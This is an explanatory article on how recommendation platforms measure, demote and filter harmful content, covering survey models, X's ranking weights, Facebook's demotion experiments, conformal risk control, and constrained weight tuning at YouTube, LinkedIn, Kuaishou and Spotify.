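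A survey about a whole week is useful for comparing the two groups in an experiment, provided the question is narrow, but it can't identify which video the ranking system should demote. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often shift answers about specific experiences, such as unwanted contact from strangers. Measures of general well-being or polarization typically shift by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most tests to detect.

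### From a few answers to a score for every item

Platforms get very few answers about single items. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Kuaishou the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of people respond, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. To use such answers in ranking, a platform has to predict what each person would have said about each video. Five of the seven platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already did this.

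The usual first step is to correct for who answers the survey. Suppose a platform shows a survey 1,000 times to a group of keen users and 1,000 times to a group of reluctant ones. The keen users give 100 answers, 20 of them complaints. The reluctant users give 10 answers, one of them a complaint. The raw complaint rate is 21 out of 110, or 19%. To correct it, the platform weights each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, so each answer from a keen user counts 10 times and each answer from a reluctant user counts 100 times. The corrected rate is 300 out of 2,000, or 15%.

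At TikTok, Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict who would respond and used its predictions to weight the answers. The survey model then did better at telling complaints from other answers. For the "inappropriate" survey, the chance that it scored a random complaint above a random non-complaint rose from 78.5% to 79.6%. But weighting can correct only for differences that the platform can observe. If the most upset people close the app before answering, weighting can't make up for their missing answers. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people answer at random.

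Next, the platform trains a model to predict survey answers from data it already has about the person and the video. The model can be small. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a lightweight layer that learns how the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, relate to survey answers. Of the videos this layer identified as matching a person's interests, 63.2% did, up from 48.3% with the earlier hand-written rules.

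Kuaishou trains its main ranking model on the survey answers as well as on billions of clicks, which could easily outweigh them. Li, He and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which clicks and watch time cannot change. The main model can use the output of these parameters, and an additional training term trains it to score videos that satisfied people above those that didn't. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% in one and 1.1% in the other.

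Finally, the prediction gets its own weight in the ranking score, as a predicted like does. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%. The drops in reports and dislikes are the stronger evidence, because the model was not trained to predict either.

These predictions are rough for any one person and video. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can improve the average over billions of ranking decisions, but they are much less suited to guaranteeing that a particular person's feed stays under a limit.

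### Why a measure gets worse when a ranking uses it

A measure can be accurate on a random sample of items and still fail on the items a ranking puts at the top. Suppose two equally engaging videos each have a true harm probability of 0.5, and a classifier scores one 0.7 and the other 0.3. The scores are right on average, but a ranking with a harm penalty shows the video scored 0.3, so harm among the videos people see is higher than the classifier predicts. The ranking selects more strongly for such underestimates when there are more candidates or the harm weight is larger.

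The link between engagement and harm makes this worse. Suppose the platform removes all 10,890 flagged items in the earlier example and fills its feeds with the most engaging 1% of the rest. If a harmful item is ten times as likely as a harmless one to reach the top, about 10 of the 9,900 items shown will be harmful, or 0.1%, the same share as in the original million. Without the removals, the share would have been about 1%. But the classifier flagged none of the remaining ten, so a dashboard based on its output would show no harm.

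The factor of ten is invented, but evidence supports the direction. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that quality falls as predicted engagement rises. A 2019 analysis at Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality. The pattern is hard to measure from the feed, because low-quality posts usually need exceptionally high predicted engagement to appear there. Imperfect quality signals are still much better than none. In Facebook's 2020 test of a mostly chronological feed, which weakened the role of those signals, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70%.

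Creators adapt too. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. They mainly reposted content that had already done well. Such people can also test posts against a harm classifier, rewording a caption or cropping an image until a version gets through. The posts that get through are the ones the classifier scores too low. Meta says it deliberately publishes less about the signals it uses to identify problematic content, to make this kind of abuse harder.

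Platforms can slow the decline by labelling fresh random samples of what people saw and retraining the classifier on them. They also need at least one measure that the ranking doesn't optimize. In Meta's test of the Reels survey model, with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%, but violations of the platform's rules fell by only 0.34%. The model was built to match interests, so the small drop in violations isn't a failure, but anyone who used the survey ratings to measure safety would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Even a separate measure becomes less reliable if teams keep using it to choose between changes, because some of the changes they keep will have looked good only by chance.

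## Demotion and exclusion of harmful items

Once a platform has estimated how harmful an item is, it can demote the item or exclude it from recommendations. The best public evidence on demotion comes from X's published ranking weights and from internal Facebook documents about several demotions the company tried.

### What a predicted report costs a post on X

Twitter first published its ranking weights in 2023, shortly before it became X. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The largest weight in magnitude was −369, for the probability that the reader would report the post, according to Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*. The probability that the reader would block or mute the author, or ask to see less, had a weight of −74.

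In August 2026 X published its current weights along with much more of its code, and it has changed some of the weights since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a summary of the latest release by Mick, an outsider, lists the weights as of early December. The table applies them to an imaginary post, with invented probabilities for one reader.

| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
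| Like | 10% | 0.708 | 0.071 |
| Click | 20% | 0.274 | 0.055 |
| Copy the link to share it | 0.5% | 20 | 0.100 |
| Tap "Not interested" | 0.1% | −55.72 | −0.056 |
| **Score without a predicted report** | | | **0.170** |
| Report | 0.05% | −234 | −0.117 |
| **Score with a predicted report** | | | **0.053** |

A one-in-2,000 chance of a report removes 69% of the score. At about one in 1,400, the score would reach zero.

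*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's August code, explains that a post with a negative total score gets a tiny positive score instead, which ranks it below every post with a positive total. X then keeps 50 posts out of a few thousand and shows the reader 35, so a strong enough penalty leaves a post with almost no chance of appearing and works like an exclusion for that reader.

The August weights apply to predictions about how one reader will respond to a post, not to the likes or reports the post already has. The popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is therefore a misreading. Reports are much rarer than likes, so a predicted report needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all. Coordinated reports don't subtract a fixed amount from a post's score, though they may still influence moderators or the next version of the model. Facebook's "Show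 less" button has a more direct effect. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, tapping it temporarily lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it.

Even published weights can mislead when read one at a time. Between August and December, X strengthened the penalty for "Not interested" by 29%, from −43.2 to −55.72, but it also raised the weight of a like by 42%, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, though it grew relative to the weight of a copied link, which stayed at 20. The report weight did not change, so it also shrank relative to likes. Whether these changes made feeds safer depends on the predicted probabilities, which X does not publish.

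X can also demote posts that push people to reply. It labels these posts, and its documentation states that it ignores predicted replies when ranking them. This needs no harm weight, and it lowers a post's ranking most when the bait would have drawn the most replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. The same code contains a 70% cut for strangers' posts with more than seven reposts per 100 likes, among other triggers, but X has it switched off.

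### Facebook's experiments

Facebook once asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a wide reach were more likely to be rated bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that a team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

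The article gives no figures for either version. According to an internal summary, the team tried a different approach because of the drop in visits. The team seems to have treated engagement as the constraint and reduced harm only as far as that constraint allowed. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no decision-making authority.

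Facebook also built a demotion for "hate bait", meaning posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. It applied this to groups but not to pages. Two people with knowledge of the discussions said the policy team had found that a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this and objected that the demotion could punish a page for its followers' comments, or let attackers get a page demoted by filling it with abuse. Any demotion based on how other people respond to a post has this weakness.

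Facebook made another change that was more like X's treatment of reply bait. Its ranking score included a prediction of how much further resharing a post would cause, and the company removed this term for posts it classified as civic or health-related. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note by a team working on societal violence, describes the removal as having proven effects on misinformation but gives no numbers.

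The team wanted to know whether removing the term from all posts would help in countries at risk of violence, where the civic classifier missed a lot. It planned a month-long test of this and two other changes. One would demote deep reshares, which are posts reshared from another person's reshare. The other would slow posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares. The three versions would together cover 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with another 1% as a comparison group.

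None of these changes requires software to understand what a post means. In crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where Facebook had already demoted deep reshares, the team had found that such changes reached more of the content that might lead to violence than its other tools did. It also thought they were easier to defend, because the company would not be judging individual posts. But a rule that ignores meaning slows flood warnings as much as rumours. The team therefore intended the changes only for crises and planned to track "essential content" as well as misinformation, inflammatory posts and visits.

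### When the penalty stopped working

Facebook's engineers knew in October 2021 that posts marked for demotion were getting more views instead of fewer, but they did not fix the problem until 11 March 2022. Gizmodo's *Oopsies*, which relays an internal report that The Verge obtained, puts the increase at up to 30% worldwide. The posts included misinformation, nudity, violence and Russian state media. The fault dated from 2019 but had caused little trouble before late 2021.

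Meta replied that it had detected inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. It said it had traced the inconsistencies to a software bug, fixed the bug, and seen no meaningful long-term effect.

Gizmodo describes the fault as a boost, but views would also rise if the penalty stopped working. In that case, a 30% increase would mean demotion had normally been removing about 23% of these posts' views, a fairly mild penalty. Either way, the classifiers could have been flagging the right posts throughout. To notice such a fault, a platform has to count the views that flagged posts receive.

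### Eligibility filters and borderline content

An eligibility filter, unlike a penalty, keeps a post out of recommendations no matter how high its predicted engagement is, though followers can usually still see it. Platforms use these filters mainly for borderline content, which they cannot eliminate by tightening their rules. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2018 that wherever Facebook drew the line between allowed and prohibited posts, people engaged more with posts closer to it. If he is right, a stricter rule only moves the problem to the new line. Facebook responded by reducing a post's distribution more the closer it came to the line, so that creators would gain less by approaching it.

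YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, such as those promoting a fake cure for a serious illness or claiming the earth is flat. Human evaluators rate some videos, and YouTube trains software on their ratings to judge the rest. People can still find the videos through search or see them on channels they subscribe to. At the end of that year, YouTube reported that Americans were spending an average of 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended to them from channels they did not subscribe to.

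TikTok's guidelines separate videos that the company removes from those it allows but keeps out of its main feed. The second group includes everything posted by users under 16. Meta's guidelines also make some permitted posts ineligible for recommendation, including posts that discuss self-harm or eating disorders. Restrictions can also depend on the viewer, and British law now requires stricter filters on what children see.

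X also applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, these posts must pass 26 checks that don't apply to posts from followed accounts. Some of these checks use classifiers that catch as much spam as possible and therefore flag more legitimate posts by mistake. Those mistakes matter less here, because the reader did not ask for these posts and many others can replace them.

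### Where to set the threshold

A filter needs a threshold, which is the predicted probability of harm at which it starts excluding items. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also excludes more harmless ones, and the number of harmless items excluded for each additional harmful one usually rises as the threshold falls. In the earlier example, a classifier caught 900 of the 1,000 harmful items in a million and wrongly flagged 9,990 harmless ones. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 600 and wrongly flag 500. The lower threshold would then exclude 300 more harmful items and 9,490 more harmless ones, or about 32 harmless items for each additional harmful one.

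The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let m be the damage from recommending a harmful item, c the damage from excluding a harmless one, and p the probability that this item is harmful. Excluding it is worthwhile if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which gives:

exclude if p > c / (c + m)

If recommending a harmful item is 99 times as bad as excluding a harmless one, the system should exclude items with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. When the reader follows the account that posted an item, wrongly excluding it might be 11 times as bad as it would be otherwise. Recommending a harmful item is then nine times as bad as excluding a harmless one, and the threshold rises to 10%. This is a reason to have separate rules for followers and strangers, as X does.

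The formula treats each mistake separately, but the same creators may suffer many of them. Videos about recovering from an eating disorder use many of the same words as videos that encourage one, so a classifier may repeatedly exclude their creator's work. An excluded video also reaches few new viewers, so the platform gets little evidence that excluding it was a mistake.

Rules about whom to check can matter as much as the threshold. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* examines how X's August code handles coordinated spam in replies. A language model flags suspicious replies, and simpler code then discards some of the results, for example if the model has flagged only one reply or if the author of the original post has already answered the suspected account. If a result is not discarded, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and labels it.

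The system does not run on replies to accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips accounts with a high internal reputation score and those with the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials. Some of these exemptions may prevent mistakes, but they also determine whose replies the platform will hide.

### The complaint of hidden suppression

Creators often complain that a platform has "shadowbanned" them, meaning it has limited their reach without telling them. This is hard to check from outside. If a filter applies only to people who don't follow the creator, followers may respond as usual while views from everyone else collapse, but the same thing can happen when non-followers don't like a video.

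X addressed the complaint when it released its code in August. The company said it wanted people to be able to check for themselves whether it was limiting their reach, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. It also added a page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file listing any labels on their account or posts, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X updated the page in September to explain possible restrictions better (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*). Instagram also has a page where creators can check whether their posts are eligible for recommendation.

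A label tells creators that X has limited them, but not necessarily why. X withholds the instructions it gives to the language model that detects reply spam, as Meta does with some of its signals. This makes the system harder to game, but it also prevents honest creators from checking the instructions. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called an earlier release of X's code "redacted" and objected that it created a false impression that outsiders could audit it. The August release contained much more, including the weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code, because the company has released only a small version of its ranking model.

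### A threshold with a guarantee

The threshold formula fails if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on them by using conformal risk control, a statistical method that chooses the threshold from records of what people flagged. The paper tests the method on recorded data and does not report any deployment.

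The method scores each video for each person, for example by the predicted probability that the person will not report it. A filter keeps videos that score at least a threshold, t, and a separate model picks the best 20 of those. The aim is to keep the share of unwanted videos on the page, meaning those the person flags, below a chosen limit, α.

To choose t, engineers need a calibration set, which consists of past users whose records they did not use to train the score. For each possible threshold, they work out which videos each user would have seen and what share of them the user flagged. Call the average of these shares R(t), and the number of users n. The engineers then choose the lowest threshold for which:

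n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With this choice, the expected share of unwanted videos for a new user is at most α.

The extra 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin. The share of the page that the new user will flag is unknown, but it cannot be more than the whole page. The left-hand side is therefore the highest average share flagged that the calibration set could have after adding the new user. If the new user is a typical member of this enlarged group, their expected share cannot be higher than the limit on that average.

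The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. Suppose the limit is 5%, and calibration users flagged 4.5% of videos at a threshold of 0.4 and 3% at 0.5. With 99 users, the left-hand side at 0.4 is 5.5%, so the engineers have to use 0.5. With 999 users it is 4.6%, and 0.4 is enough. With fewer than 19 users, no threshold qualifies.

The guarantee still holds with a score that barely separates wanted videos from unwanted ones, but the engineers then have to set a very strict threshold and lose many good videos. Losing those videos is still better than running a feed that exceeds its limit while appearing to meet it.

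The guarantee requires new users to resemble the calibration users. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their statistical pattern. A new kind of spam or a change in people's tastes could break it. Retraining the scoring model can also make the old threshold invalid, so engineers would have to calibrate again.

The proof also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the unwanted share, which is not always true. De Toni and colleagues give an example with four videos, in which the unwanted one scores 5 and the others score 1. When all four are on the page, a quarter of the page is unwanted. Raising the threshold above 1 removes the other three videos and leaves only the unwanted one. To get the unwanted share below 10%, the filter has to remove everything.

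The researchers fill the gaps with videos that the person has already seen and did not flag. This mostly works, but people sometimes flag a video only on the second viewing, often after skipping it the first time. The unwanted share exceeded the limit when the researchers allowed any unflagged video as a replacement, but stayed within it when they required that the person had watched at least some of the video.

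Tests of the method used records from Kuaishou covering 5,657 users and more than three million viewings. With four different scoring models, the share of unwanted videos was at or below the target, but the page became less relevant. Removing videos made the ranking much worse as the target became stricter, and replacing them with old videos reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Removing all unwanted videos meant removing or replacing the entire page.

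The guarantee limits an average, so some people can still see far more unwanted videos than the limit. The test used one threshold for everyone, and people who flagged a lot had a disproportionate influence on it, so the filter probably removed more videos than necessary for people who flagged little.

Flags were rare in the Kuaishou data, as complaints are on other platforms. Most users flagged nothing during the month, and of those who did, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. They watched about the same proportion of the videos they flagged as of the ones they didn't, so watch time would not have been a good substitute for flags.

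## Systems that adjust their own weights to meet a limit

A threshold or harm weight that works today may be wrong after the next retraining, so engineers have to keep adjusting it. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu et al., 2024) reports that the team at YouTube often had to search for new weights when it used fixed ones. At some companies, engineers now set the level a metric has to keep, and software finds the weights.

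### YouTube's daily search

YouTube's program is called Automated Constraint Targeting, or ACT. Chang and colleagues give it a floor for each guarded metric, and it looks for the smallest weights that keep every metric at or above its floor:

minimize w₁² + … + wₙ² subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every i

Here wᵢ is the weight on guarded metric i, εᵢ is the metric's floor, and Sᵢ(w) is the level the metric would reach if YouTube ranked videos with the weights w. Setting all the weights to zero leaves the original ranking unchanged, so the smallest weights that meet the floors should change it least. The problem leaves out the original objective, which in YouTube's tests was a prediction of long-term satisfaction, and uses closeness to the original ranking as a proxy for it.

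Sᵢ(w) is hard to know because YouTube can't try every set of weights on its users. Its ordinary logs would be misleading, since they mostly contain videos that the current ranking favours. For a small share of requests, YouTube therefore picks two candidate videos at random and shows them in prominent positions. For each pair, ACT works out which video would score higher under a proposed set of weights, then averages the guarded property over these winners. If the property is likes, for example, the estimate is the share of winners that viewers liked. YouTube can use the same pairs to test any number of sets of weights.

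The six items from the earlier worked example show how the search works. Suppose the average harm of the winners must be at most 0.10, which means their average chance of being harmless must be at least 0.90. ACT would try a grid of weights on the 15 pairs that the six items make.

| Harm weight | Average harm of the winners |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.129 |
| 8 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.085 |
| 16 | 0.053 |

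The smallest weight that meets the limit is 12. If retraining then raises every engagement prediction by half, 12 no longer meets the limit and the next search returns 16. Repeating the search corrects the drift that undermines a fixed penalty.

But with a weight of 12, the three items on the page are A, B and D, and their average harm is 0.11, which is over the limit. Being the better of two items is easier than being among the best three of six, and here the items near the top are more harmful, so an estimate from pairs has to be checked against real experiments. Across 100 past A/B tests, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the estimated and actual changes in one guarded metric, so the estimate accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. But correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size, because an estimator that always predicted half the true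 change would have a perfect correlation.

With several metrics, the grid quickly becomes too large. Ten possible values for each of six weights make a million combinations. ACT can split the metrics into small groups and search one group at a time while the other weights stay fixed. In production, YouTube tunes one metric at a time, which is safe only if the metrics barely affect one another. When the team reversed the tuning order for two metrics, ACT chose the same weight for the first one.

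YouTube repeats the whole process about once a day and exports a separate ranking formula for the live system and for each experiment. The separate formulas make experiments easier to interpret, since a new model might otherwise appear to improve satisfaction only because it had let a guarded metric fall.

To test ACT, the team used a version of the ranking model that they knew would lower a guarded metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT. The smaller drop was still nearly three times the 0.8% that a routine retraining causes. A second metric rose by 0.39% with a fixed weight and changed by 0.03% with ACT, which was within the margin of error.

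The second result points to a side effect of always choosing the smallest sufficient weight. If a new model happens to reduce harm, the search lowers the penalty until harm is back near the limit. Harm then usually stays near the limit, and a lasting reduction requires someone to tighten the limit.

### LinkedIn's price for each inactive member

ACT finds a few weights that apply to everyone, whereas LinkedIn computed a separate weight for each of millions of members. Its "People You May Know" feature suggests people to connect with, and its models had learned mostly from active members. Inactive members therefore got few invitations and had little reason to return. LinkedIn had tried promoting them at random, with inconsistent results. It had also added a weighted prediction of retention to the ranking score, but retention did not improve.

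Acharya, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace*, instead set a minimum. Each selected inactive member should get at least one invitation on average. They wrote this as a linear program, in which xᵢⱼ is the probability that viewer i sees inactive member j among the suggestions:

maximize the sum of xᵢⱼsᵢⱼ over all pairs

subject to:

- for each viewer i, the sum of xᵢⱼ is at most δ
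- for each inactive member j, the sum of xᵢⱼpᵢⱼ is at least 1

The existing ranking score, sᵢⱼ, combines the chance pᵢⱼ that the viewer sends an invitation, the chance that the member accepts it, and the predicted value of the connection. The cap δ limits how many inactive members each viewer sees.

This program has billions of variables, so LinkedIn solves it through its dual, which has one weight λⱼ for each inactive member. The solver starts with trial weights, works out whom each viewer would see, and adds up the expected invitations for each inactive member. It raises the weight of a member who would get less than one invitation and lowers the weight of a member who would get more, then repeats until the weights settle. A small squared term makes the probabilities change smoothly as the weights change. The run takes up to six hours.

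LinkedIn's servers need only the weights λⱼ. When someone opens the page, the server adds pᵢⱼλⱼ to each inactive member's score, where pᵢⱼ is the member's chance of being invited. Suppose an inactive member has a score of 0.178 and a 10% chance of being invited, and an active member scores 0.20. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the inactive member's score, raising it to 0.228 and putting that member ahead.

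In early tests, the first version solved the problem for a sample of 300,000 inactive members and gave the others the average weight of similar members. Many inactive members were missing from the two weeks of data used each day, so the team kept the highest weight each member had ever received. These weights came from different days' solutions, so together they did not solve the problem for any single day. After about ten days, more than half of the inactive members outscored every active member, and accepted invitations fell in all groups.

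The team then made the solver fast enough for the full problem and set δ at 5 for inactive viewers and 10 for active ones. Invitations to inactive members rose by as much as 900%, while the acceptance rate for active members fell by as much as 30%. The strict cap on showing inactive members led to the rise in invitations because it applied only inside the solver. There it made the minimum harder to reach, which raised the weights, and the servers used those weights without enforcing the cap.

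After trying four looser caps, LinkedIn chose a cap of 20. Accepted invitations rose by 4.64% among inactive members who visited at least once in six months and by 1.95% among members who visited once in three months. The total for all members did not change significantly, and LinkedIn introduced the system for almost all of its 850 million members. These results show that the adjusted weights helped inactive members, but they don't show how many of those members reached the minimum of one invitation.

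LinkedIn's *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer version of the solver that runs on graphics processors and is at least ten times as fast on this kind of matching problem.

The same kind of program could limit harm to each viewer if engineers multiplied each xᵢⱼ by the predicted harm of item j and capped the viewer's total. This would help because an average can hide the people who keep getting the worst pages. But LinkedIn's experience suggests that the servers would also have to check the cap directly, because the weights alone do not enforce it.

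### Kuaishou's two-stage learning

One video can affect how long a person keeps watching and what they do later. Reinforcement learning accounts for this by training a system, through trial and error, to maximize a reward over a whole session. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for maximizing watch time at Kuaishou while keeping interactions such as shares and comments above a set minimum.

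The standard method adds interactions such as likes and comments to watch time, each with its own multiplier, and trains the system on the total. Every view produces some watch time, but in public data from Kuaishou only 1.61% of views led to a like and 0.24% to a comment, so the rarer signals had little effect on training. Finding good multipliers was also slow, because each combination required another long training run.

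The team therefore trained the system in two stages. Each stage has an actor, which chooses videos, and a critic, which predicts the future reward. The first stage learns only to increase interactions. The second learns to increase watch time, but its actor has to stay close to the first one. With one kind of interaction, the solution is:

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(A(a)/λ)

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the first actor chooses video a, and π(a) is the probability that the new actor chooses it. A(a) is how much more watch time the critic predicts from this choice than from a typical one. The larger λ is, the closer the new actor stays to the first.

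For example, suppose the first actor chooses one video 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and A is 0 for the first video and 1 for the second. With λ = 10, the second video's probability rises only to 22%. With λ = 1 it rises to 40%, and with λ = 0.5 to 65%.

In a live test against Kuaishou's existing ranking, the two-stage method raised watch time by 0.379%, shares by 3.376% and downloads by 1.733%, but lowered comments by 0.619%. The standard method, which uses a single combined reward, raised watch time by 0.309% but lowered shares by 0.707% and comments by 1.313%. The results cover only one day, after a couple of days of training. Kuaishou then launched the two-stage method fully.

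The method is a weaker constraint than its name suggests, because the floors on interactions appear in the original problem but not in the solution, which replaces them with closeness to the first actor. The team also set λ by hand, using the same value for every kind of interaction. The earlier paper *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) explains that companies compete for people's limited attention, so watch time comes first, while shares and comments "could be sacrificed mildly".

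Making the constraint stronger did not always protect the interactions. On recorded data, the team varied λ from 0.00001 to 0.1. Watch time fell as λ rose, as expected, but the interaction metrics were best at 0.0001 and worse at both lower and higher values. When the constraint was too strong, it interfered with learning and worsened even the metrics it was meant to protect.

The recorded data also included clicks on a "hate" button, which people used on 0.048% of views. According to the estimates, the standard combined-reward method raised watch time by 1.70% over a copy of the existing recommendations but also raised hate responses by 28.1%. The two-stage method raised watch time by 2.23% and cut hate responses by 18.83%. Another method cut hate responses by 57% but also cut watch time by 7.4%. These estimates come from old data on 150 popular videos, and the reported live test results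 did not include hate responses. They still show how a system can increase a rare harm while optimizing a score that includes it.

An earlier Kuaishou system, described in *PASTO* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2021), maximized watch time while allowing likes and shares to fall by no more than 2%. It learned probabilities for several sets of ranking weights and drew one set at random for each visit, much as the worked example mixed two feeds. The best single set raised watch time by 0.42% but lowered likes by 1.67% and shares by 1.31%. The mixture raised watch time by 0.64%, likes by 0.33% and shares by 0.54%.

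### Spotify's changing weight within a playlist

A system can also adjust its weights while it generates recommendations one at a time. In *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026), Moor, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify added a rule to a model that builds playlists track by track. The rule gives a bonus to tracks from a chosen set until the playlist has enough of them. It works on top of the trained model, so engineers can change the target without retraining the model.

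At each position, the system picks the track with the highest value of:

relevance + λ × b

Here b is 1 for tracks in the chosen set and 0 for others, though the method also allows other values. The weight λ starts at 1. After k tracks, if n of them are from the set, it becomes:

λ = exp(−η(n − kR/K))

K is the length of the playlist, R is the target number of tracks from the set, and η controls how strongly the weight reacts.

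Suppose a playlist of ten needs three tracks from the set, and η is 1. If the first track is from the set, the playlist is ahead of schedule and λ falls to 0.50. If the next three are not, λ rises to 0.67, 0.90 and then 1.22. A fixed weight would give every position the same bonus, even after the playlist had reached the target.

Spotify tested the method on about one million users in more than 150 countries, with 600,000 personalized playlists. Compared with a system that optimized only for listening, the changing weight raised the chosen set's share of streams by 5.44% and a fixed weight by 3.60%. Total listening time did not fall. People skipped slightly more tracks with both methods, 0.16% more with the changing weight and 0.42% more with the fixed one. The changing weight gave a better trade-off, but these figures don't measure how often playlists reached their targets.

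The method has a mathematical bound on how far a playlist can fall short of its target, if the target is achievable and relevance scores change in a fairly regular way from track to track. A larger η tightens this bound but may reduce relevance. In tests on recorded data, a small η led to more listening when the target was low, but a high target needed a larger η.

The same rule could limit harm in a playlist or feed if the weight became a penalty on predicted harm that grew as the predicted harm of earlier items added up. Users would get the least protection from the first items, though, unless engineers also raised the starting weight.

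### What the constraints protect

Some companies are now automating more than the search for weights. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at Meta that reconfigures a live recommender every three days. The model reviews the measured effects of its recent changes and proposes new settings, which ordinary optimization software then adjusts to fit a fixed budget. On one service this raised engagement at no extra serving cost, and on another it cut costs without reducing engagement. The software can guarantee that the settings fit the budget because it can calculate the serving cost in advance. Harm has to be estimated, so the software could not guarantee a limit on it in the same way.

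Here is what each system maximizes and what it constrains:

| Source | Maximizes | Constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, LinkedIn | Clicks on homepage boxes | Minimum views or clicks for some boxes |
| Ding and colleagues, Kuaishou | Watch time | Falls in likes and shares |
| Cai and colleagues, Kuaishou | Watch time | Shares, downloads and comments, loosely |
| Acharya and colleagues, LinkedIn | Value of suggested connections | Minimum invitations for inactive members; how many of them each viewer sees |
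| Chang and colleagues, YouTube | Predicted long-term satisfaction, with the least change to the ranking | "A video property" and a metric for the mix of formats |
| Moor and colleagues, Spotify | Relevance of tracks | Minimum share for an undisclosed set of tracks |
| Azhar and colleagues, Meta | Engagement, or savings in serving cost | Serving cost, or engagement |
| De Toni and colleagues, recorded data only | Relevance of videos | Share of videos that people flag |

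No live system in the table can be shown to limit harm. YouTube's "video property" could be a measure of harm, since the paper lists responsibility among the goals that recommenders balance, but it could equally be something like a video's age or length. Spotify doesn't disclose what kind of tracks it chose, because the subject is sensitive. Companies may well have unpublished harm constraints, but there is almost no published evidence of how such constraints perform in practice.

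The closest exceptions from 2025 and 2026, De Toni and colleagues' limit on flagged videos and *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), are not deployed systems. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* treats moderation across a whole platform as a feedback problem. Its software selects among several kinds of intervention, measures the effects and adjusts. In simulations of two scenarios, this approach had the lowest overall losses and helped the platform recover from a sudden shock, but a simulated platform responds only in the ways its designers programmed.

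### How the limits can fail

Hate responses, like "Not Interested" taps, are rare, so estimates of them are noisy. At the response rates in Kuaishou's data, an estimate like YouTube's would need about 34 times as many random pairs to measure hate responses as precisely as likes.

If a system aims exactly at the limit, random error will put the true level on the wrong side about half the time, even if the system's estimate is unbiased. De Toni and colleagues' safety margin addresses one form of this problem. Ding and colleagues instead average all their past readings, which reduces the noise but makes the system slower to respond to changes in people's behaviour.

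Some limits are impossible to meet. Suppose an inactive LinkedIn member could appear to only five viewers, each with a 10% chance of sending an invitation. Even if all five saw the member, the expected number of invitations would be 0.5, so no weight could raise it to a minimum of one. The solver would keep raising the weight anyway, and the member would appear ahead of more suitable people. ACT's published algorithm chooses the smallest weights that pass, but does not specify what to do when none pass. The fallback matters for a harm limit because reusing yesterday's weights could leave people exposed to whatever change had made the limit unreachable.

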